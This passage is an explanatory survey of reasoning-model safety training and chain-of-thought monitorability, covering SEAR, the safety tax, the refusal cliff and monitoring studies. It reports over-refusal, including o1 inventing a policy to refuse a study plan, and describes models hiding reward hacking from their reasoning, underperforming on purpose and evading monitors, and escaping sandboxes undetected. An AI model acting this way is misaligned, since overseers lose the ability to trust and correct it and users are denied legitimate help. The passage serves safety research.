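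Kim and Kumar, who both worked on TARS, later took the opposite approach to harmful reasoning. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), they argue that safety reasoning is often a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has already made. In mathematics, a model can follow a wrong idea, notice the mistake and recover. They wanted a model to be able to consider a harmful reading of a request in the same way and still end with the right answer.

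They first ran 1,000 harmful WildJailbreak prompts through four open reasoning models, including gpt-oss-20b. Most chains of thought stayed harmless, but when the reasoning became harmful, the answer tended to as well. This shows that the models recover poorly, but it is weaker evidence of rubber-stamping, since an openly harmful request may need little thought. The experiments by Ri and colleagues are more direct evidence of rubber-stamping, because switching reasoning off usually didn't change the outcome.

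SEAR, short for Safety Exploration through Adversarial Reasoning, starts from the 1.5-billion-parameter TARS model as it was before reinforcement learning. On harmful prompts, it gives the two parts of a response competing rewards:

reward for reasoning = min(M(reasoning), 0.3)

reward for answer = 1 − M(answer)

M is the highest moderation score across all harm categories, as in TARS. The cap of 0.3 removes any incentive to write extremely harmful reasoning. On harmless prompts, a reward model and a judge model score helpfulness instead.

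Adding the two rewards together made the reasoning increasingly harmful, even on harmless prompts, and made the answers to those harmless prompts less helpful. The problem is credit assignment, which three invented responses to the same harmful prompt illustrate.

| Response | Reasoning reward | Answer reward | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explores the harm, then refuses | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Refuses without exploring | 0.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
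| Explores the harm, then partly complies | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |

The last two responses have the same summed reward, so training discourages every token in both, including the second response's safe answer. SEAR compares reasoning only with reasoning and answers only with answers. The average is 0.2 for reasoning and 0.9 for answers, so training makes the third response's reasoning more likely and its answer less likely, and it makes the second response's answer more likely. With this change, harmful reasoning rose to a moderate level and the answers stayed safe.

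Training still fluctuated, so Kim and Kumar trained four models and averaged their parameters. They did the same for the versions they compared with SEAR, then tested all of them on two automated attacks and three sets of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. The score combines the share of attacks resisted with the share of harmless prompts answered.

| Model | Combined score |
|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only, as in TARS | 0.892 |
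| Sum of both rewards | 0.910 |
| Separate rewards (SEAR) | 0.930 |
| TARS, 7 billion parameters | 0.909 |

About half of the gain came from rewarding harmful reasoning at all, and the other half from separating the rewards. A small SEAR model also did better than a TARS model more than four times its size.

The combined score is a quadratic mean, the square root of the average of the two squared shares, so it does not give the over-refusal rate on its own. A strong result on one measure can offset a weak result on the other. A score of 0.930 could describe a model that gets 93% on both measures, or one that resists every attack but refuses about 15% of harmless prompts. A model that refused everything would still score 0.71. However, Kim and Kumar report that SEAR has the lowest over-refusal among the models they compared.

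SEAR was also safer when an attacker supplied the first sentences of its reasoning. When another model wrote harmful openings, SEAR's answers scored 0.901 for safety on one set of harmful prompts, compared with 0.869 for the model rewarded only for its answers. On a second set, SEAR scored 0.815 and the other model scored 0.769.

The reason SEAR refuses less is not settled. Kim and Kumar think exploring harmful readings helps the model tell ambiguous requests apart, but the reward for exploration applies only to harmful prompts. In one of their examples, the model works through a guide to blackmail step by step, decides to stop and gives a one-line refusal. This shows the model can recover from harmful reasoning, which is a different skill from finding the harmless meaning of an ambiguous question.

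The combined methods therefore treat a harmful chain of thought in incompatible ways. DeepSeek penalises it, OpenAI's safe completions ignore it, weighted DPO penalises it in proportion to its share of the harm, and SEAR rewards it up to a limit. None of these experiments compares all four on one model. The choice also depends on who can read the reasoning. Anyone who runs an open model can read its reasoning, so an open model trained with SEAR could expose harmful content there even if it leaves that content out of its answer.

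### What developers disclose about current models

OpenAI publishes far more about how its models perform than about how it trains them. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) describes reasoning training in almost the same words as the GPT-5 card a year earlier. According to the card, reinforcement learning teaches the models to think before answering, which helps them follow OpenAI's policies. The card's general account of training does not specify the rewards, their weights or the order of the stages.

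The card gives more detail on biology. OpenAI built the safety training data around particular threats, using real conversations, generated examples and mixtures of the two. It added data where earlier models had refused too little or too much. OpenAI trains the model separately from the classifiers that monitor it, so that they are less likely to both miss the same request. The table converts the card's biology results into error rates for the models without those classifiers.

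| Model | Unsafe, most severe prompts | Unsafe, dual-use prompts | Needless refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 10.0% | 7.9% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 3.9% | 4.5% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 4.2% | 7.4% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.7% | 8.9% | 1.1% |

GPT-5.4 was the safest of these models but also refused benign requests most often. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused needlessly but gave slightly more unsafe answers than GPT-5.5. OpenAI's own results still show a trade-off between safety and needless refusals, even with reasoning and newer rewards combined. Both recent models nevertheless did better than GPT-5.2 on severe prompts and on needless refusals.

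OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at completing requests safely and avoiding needless refusals. It mentions new robustness training and changes to how answers are graded in reinforcement learning, but doesn't describe either. OpenAI does disclose that it trained the model to adjust its refusal boundary, so it can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. Two people who ask the same question can therefore get different answers by design, and a single benchmark score cannot measure that difference.

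Human preferences still have some role. The GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 cards both list information from users and human trainers among the models' training data. According to OpenAI, GPT-5 also had a router that chose which model should answer and learned partly from how often users preferred each response. Other rewards came from automatic scores, including one that measured flattery and one that measured whether the model admitted that a task was impossible.

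None of these OpenAI documents says how many human comparisons are still used in training, or how heavily they are weighted relative to model judgements. The paper on safe completions also does not say whether people or models supplied the labels for its helpfulness score. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act Public Summary of Training Content* gives some quantities, but only in broad bands, such as "more than 1 million hours" of audio.

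Anthropic has published token counts for its document training experiments and mentions a preference model from its RLHF training. DeepSeek was more specific about R1, reporting that another model produced all the helpfulness comparisons.

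## How safety reasoning fails and how far it can be read

Training a model to reason can weaken refusals that it learned earlier, and restoring them can reduce its new reasoning ability. A model can also recognise that a request is harmful while reasoning and answer it anyway, or refuse once and comply on the next attempt. But reasoning also gives overseers a chain of thought to read, which an RLHF chat model that answers directly does not provide. How much that text reveals depends partly on how developers train the model.

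### The safety tax

DeepSeek-R1 was much easier to jailbreak than DeepSeek-V3, but their later training differed too much to attribute this to reasoning alone. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) examined a simpler case in *Safety Tax*. They fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a reasoning model that other researchers had built from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, on 1,000 harmful questions. They trained one version on SafeChain's long reasoning and another on DirectRefusal, a dataset that pairs each question with the same short thought and a flat refusal.

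The table gives the share of harmful answers to 1,000 test questions, and accuracy on competition mathematics (AIME), science questions (GPQA) and a broader mathematics test (MATH-500).

| Model | Harmful answers | AIME | GPQA | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 16.7% | 16.7% | 40.4% | 65.2% |
| After reasoning training | 60.4% | 40.0% | 58.6% | 91.6% |
| Then SafeChain | 30.8% | 30.0% | 51.5% | 87.4% |
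| Then DirectRefusal | 0.8% | 13.3% | 35.4% | 48.8% |

Reasoning training more than tripled the rate of harmful answers. DirectRefusal almost eliminated them but left the model worse than the original chat model on all three reasoning tests. SafeChain preserved most of the reasoning ability but removed only about half of the harmful answers.

Huang and colleagues call the lost accuracy a safety tax. *SAVeR²* (2026) defines it relative to the reasoning model before safety training:

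safety tax = max(0, J(θ₀) − J(θ))

Here J is reasoning performance, and θ₀ and θ are the model's parameters before and after safety training. Averaged over the three tests, the tax was 7.1 percentage points for SafeChain and 30.9 for DirectRefusal.

Two other reasoning models built on the same chat model gave harmful answers 50.7% and 29.5% of the time. DirectRefusal lowered these rates to 6.3% and 1.2%, but each model's GPQA score fell by about 15 points. With SafeChain, the first model, which was R1-distilled, lost only 1 point but still gave harmful answers 42.1% of the time. The second lost 8 points and became no safer. Huang and colleagues suggest that the R1-distilled model lost little because a larger R1-distilled model had written SafeChain's examples. This fits the argument behind ThinkSafe that training does less damage when the examples resemble the model's own writing.

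The size of the safety tax depends heavily on the training recipe. DirectRefusal contains no ordinary problems, and five passes through identical short thoughts may have taught the model to think briefly about everything. Models trained on STAR-1, which also used 1,000 examples, lost far less accuracy in its developers' tests. *Safety Tax* also measures harm broadly, and one of its examples of a harmful answer is telling a user a Spanish swear word. Its main results don't show how often models refuse harmless requests, so DirectRefusal's 0.8% may partly reflect blanket refusal.

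Researchers have tried several ways to reduce the safety tax. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes RPSA, a method that freezes the parameters most important for reasoning during safety training. *SAVeR²* briefly fine-tunes the model on safety reasoning, then selects moderately difficult prompts for reinforcement learning.

Reasoning models can also be among the safest. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), from Huawei, compared 32 models with 3 to 235 billion parameters, and the three safest were all reasoning models. The researchers credit reasoning and self-reflection, but the models' safety training may matter as much. Two of the three were OpenAI's gpt-oss models, and OpenAI trained at least the smaller one with deliberative alignment. The study also found that distillation and later training can weaken a model's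 safety.

### Refusals that disappear just before the answer

Many unsafe reasoning models seem close to refusing until the last moment. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a probe to predict from a model's activations whether it would refuse. For the activations h at one token, the probe calculates

refusal score = σ(w · h + b)

where σ is the logistic function and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The probe learned from 256 examples and was over 95% accurate on examples it had not seen.

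The researchers then calculated the score at every token, from the start of a harmful prompt to the end of the reasoning. In poorly protected models, the score rose and then levelled off at about the same level as in well-protected ones. It dropped sharply over the last few tokens, which form a fixed marker that closes the chain of thought, and the model went on to answer. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Models that resisted attacks well, such as Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no drop.

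However, the probe may partly detect a dangerous topic rather than an intention to refuse, because its examples of refusals came from harmful questions and its examples of ordinary replies came from harmless conversations. Earlier work by In and colleagues found that R1-distilled models can classify a request as harmful and still answer it.

A second experiment gives stronger evidence because it changed the models' behaviour. Yin and colleagues identified a small set of attention heads that pushed the score down at the cliff. Disabling about 3% of the heads reduced the attack success rate to below 10%. Cutting the reasoning short also made the score drop less and refusals more common, so something in the reasoning seems to contribute to the drop.

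The cliff also suggested a cheaper repair. If the model already recognises the harm, it may need only a few examples to carry that recognition into its answer. The researchers scored each possible training example by the size of its drop:

misalignment score = I − I′

where I is the refusal score on the plateau and I′ is the score at the end. From about 40,000 WildJailbreak examples, they kept the 700 with the largest drops. The table shows results for the 7-billion-parameter R1-distilled model. JailbreakBench contains direct harmful requests, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

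| Training examples | Attack success, JailbreakBench | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Accuracy, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 38.0% | 45.4% |
| All 40,000 | 1.0% | 1.0% | 42.9% |
| About 5,600 chosen by a judge model | 1.5% | 1.8% | 43.7% |
| 700 with the largest drops | 3.0% | 6.0% | 44.7% |

The 700 examples gave most of the full dataset's protection and lowered accuracy less than a third as much. But the other selections were all much larger, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the benefit came from choosing examples by their drop. STAR-1 had already shown that about 1,000 examples can be enough. These results also don't include refusals of harmless requests.

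Models can also reason themselves out of a refusal before the marker that closes their written reasoning, according to research presented at ICLR 2026.

### Unsafe behaviour left over from the base model

Many open versions of deliberative alignment use a stronger reasoning model as the teacher and an ordinary chat model as the student. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) tested 42 such pairs in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, matching each of seven teachers (1.5 to 70 billion parameters) with each of six students (0.5 to 14 billion).

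The teacher models wrote reasoning and answers for harmful requests from the STAR-1 project's pool of 41,000, and the student models trained on the examples that passed a safety classifier. Larger teachers wrote safer responses but did not always produce safer students. Training on a small teacher's examples could badly reduce a large student's general performance. The 14-billion-parameter student lost 48% to 57% of its performance on general tests after learning from the 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

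The researchers also sampled eight responses to each harmful prompt. For a significant fraction of the prompts that a student had failed on a single attempt, more than half of the repeated responses were safe. Many failures were therefore due to chance rather than a consistent tendency to comply. If a model has a 30% chance of giving an unsafe answer to every prompt, its attack success rate on single attempts is 30%, but at least five of its eight answers would be unsafe for only about 6% of prompts. However, someone who asked the same question eight times would get at least one unsafe answer 94% of the time.

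Pathmanathan and Huang trace the unsafe responses to the student's original model. At each token, they compared the predictions of the trained student with those of the same model before safety training. The two sets of predictions were closer on unsafe responses than on safe ones. The internal activations at the end of a response showed a clearer separation, and this led to a rule for choosing among the eight samples:

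chosen response = the r with the lowest cos(h(r), h₀(r))

Here h(r) and h₀(r) are the activations of the trained and original models at the last token of response r, and cos is their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction. The rule picks the response on which training has changed the model's activations most.

The table shows changes relative to a single sample, averaged across all 42 pairs after supervised fine-tuning. A change of −31.3% would lower an attack success rate of 40% to about 27%. DAN is a collection of jailbreak prompts.

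| Rule for choosing among eight | Attack success, DAN | Attack success, WildJailbreak | Attack success, StrongREJECT | Mathematics accuracy | General knowledge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | +1.5% | −0.3% | +2.6% | −1.6% | −1.0% |
| Highest self-certainty | +46.2% | +75.5% | +87.2% | +6.0% | −5.8% |
| Predictions differ most from the original model | −19.1% | −17.0% | −31.9% | −29.8% | −36.4% |
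| Activations differ most from the original model | −28.2% | −31.3% | −35.4% | −7.6% | −11.4% |

Choosing the response with the highest self-certainty works for mathematics, but it made the students much less safe. The activation rule made them safer but less accurate, and it requires eight responses and a second model for every request. When applied after reinforcement learning, the rule reduced attack success by 21.9%, 35.3% and 48.0% on the three tests, so reinforcement learning had not removed the inconsistency. Choosing the best layer for each model and benchmark gave larger reductions, but a developer could not know that layer in advance.

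The rule made almost no difference to ordinary instruction-tuned models, which suggests that the inconsistency comes from teaching a model to reason. It also added little against PAIR attacks. Deliberative alignment alone lowered PAIR's success rate from 88% to 68% on one student model and from 68% to 18% on another. With the rule, the rates were 66% and 18%.

The link to the original model could simply mean that the rule favours refusals in general. Safety training taught these students to refuse, so a refusal differs more from the original model's behaviour than a compliant answer does. Tests of mathematics and general knowledge would not reveal an increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

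### What an overseer gains from the reasoning

When an RLHF chat model refuses a harmless request, an overseer sees only the refusal and any explanation the model adds. When o1 refused to write a study plan, OpenAI's monitor could also read its chain of thought, which showed that o1 had invented a policy. Reading the reasoning may be more useful with an agent, because it can reveal a harmful plan before the agent acts on it.

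*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, describes this access as a fragile opportunity for AI safety. Monitorability here means how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading the chain of thought. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses the word more broadly in its *Technical primer* (2026), which also counts evidence from a system's actions and outputs.

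According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring only its actions and outputs. *Monitoring Monitorability*, presented at ICML 2026, reports that leading models were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that longer chains of thought were usually easier to monitor. Although brief safety reasoning was earlier found to protect a model about as well as long reasoning, a one-sentence verdict gives an overseer much less to check.

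The reasoning text is also an incomplete record of how the model reached its answer. Some safety reasoning only justifies a decision the model has already made. A monitor can still catch misconduct when a task is too hard for the model to complete without writing down its steps, or when the model has no reason or ability to hide them.

In March 2026, OpenAI found that several leading models struggled to follow instructions about what their chains of thought should contain, although they could control their answers. Larger open models did somewhat better, but control declined with more post-training and longer reasoning. These results are reassuring because a model that can't shape its reasoning when told to probably can't hide much from a monitor.

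### How training can spoil the evidence

The main danger is rewarding or penalising the content of the reasoning, which OpenAI avoids in the reinforcement learning stage of deliberative alignment. If a grader penalises every mention of a bad plan, a model can earn more reward either by giving up the plan or by not mentioning it.

Google measured the problem in a small training run that was not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from the Gemini 4 Argon safety card. During training that put pressure on the chain of thought, signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant.

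Suppose actual hacks increased at the same rate as signs of hacking. For every 100 hacks at the start, the model would have mentioned 89 in its reasoning and left out 11. By the end there would be 126 hacks, with 80 mentioned and 46 left out. A monitor that counted only mentions would show a slight improvement, even though hacking had increased and unmentioned hacks had quadrupled.

Smaller amounts of training pressure on chains of thought may do little harm. OpenAI disclosed that it had accidentally graded chains of thought while training several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant and GPT-5.4 mini. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it could not rule out effects that are harder to measure. OpenAI still expects that enough of this pressure would make reasoning less reliable as evidence, and it is working on ways to prevent further accidents. In Redwood Research's outside assessment,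 *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the reviewer wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

The same risk applies to DeepSeek's safety reward and weighted DPO, which both penalise harmful reasoning. If the chain of thought contains less harmful reasoning after this training, that is weak evidence that the model has stopped considering harmful actions.

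Deliberative alignment reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because its supervised stage still trains the model to write reasoning that cites the right rules. An overseer can't tell from the text alone whether a cited rule guided the answer or the model has learned that safety reasoning usually includes citations. Anti-scheming training raises a similar difficulty, because the trained models also mentioned more often that they were being tested.

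### Monitorability in late 2026

OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, published in September 2026, reports that the model behaved better but its reasoning was less informative. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was also better at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI instructed it to evade monitoring, Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations undetected, and it sometimes escaped notice on sabotage tasks.

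Those failures came largely from tests that pushed Astra to evade monitors, so they show that it can do so, but not how often it does so unprompted. OpenAI also found no evidence of hidden messages in ordinary-looking reasoning, which it takes as a sign that evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

If the system that flagged the coding tasks relied on Astra's reasoning, part of the drop in flags could reflect lower monitorability. A model that misbehaves less can still have more undetected problems if it is harder to monitor. If one model misbehaves 20 times in 10,000 tasks and a monitor catches 90% of the cases, 2 go unnoticed. If its successor misbehaves only 10 times but the monitor catches 70%, 3 go unnoticed. OpenAI has extended monitoring to all external uses of Astra that involve tools, and it acknowledges the need for auditing methods that don't depend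 on the chain of thought.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* measured monitorability indirectly, by how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what its written reasoning contains. Better pretraining, measured by how accurately a base model predicts text, improved unwritten reasoning, as did some changes in architecture. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its written reasoning.

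This makes the March results, in which control seemed to weaken with further training, less reassuring. Deliberative alignment uses both reinforcement learning and model-generated reasoning, so it could contribute to the problem, but so could ordinary training in mathematics or code. The researchers call their measures imperfect but still expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models become more capable.

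AISI reached a similar conclusion from its pre-release tests of models. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than expected. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about 6 minutes for models AISI had tested earlier.

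Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but they still had difficulty keeping this up over tens of thousands of words. As with OpenAI's tests, the results don't show how often models do this in ordinary use.

Another AISI experiment shows that an overseer who cannot see a model's reasoning may miss sandbox escapes. Models tried to leave simulated sandboxes, which restrict what an agent can access, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off escaped undetected in 45% of its attempts, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions.

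AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) argues that oversight matters more because developers can't yet guarantee that agents will behave as intended, and mentions recent incidents, including one during AISI's own testing. Monitoring remains useful, but these results make it risky to assume that training models to reason will always produce reasoning people can read.

Training might also make the reasoning more informative. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra training stage that rewards a chain of thought T for carrying information about the model's answer A to a prompt x. The standard measure is mutual information:

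I(T; A | x) = E[log p(A | x, T) − log p(A | x)]

The measure is zero if reading the reasoning T does not help to predict the answer A. If the reasoning raises the probability of the actual answer from 20% to 80%, that example contributes log(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. The method needs no monitor during training, so the model does not learn to satisfy one.

The method improved monitorability in all three tested models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, for example because earlier training had compressed it or taught the model to hide information from a monitor. It also helped monitors predict unsafe responses in models without such damage. Still, a chain of thought can predict an answer accurately while leaving out the motive for it, which an overseer looking for deception would need to know.
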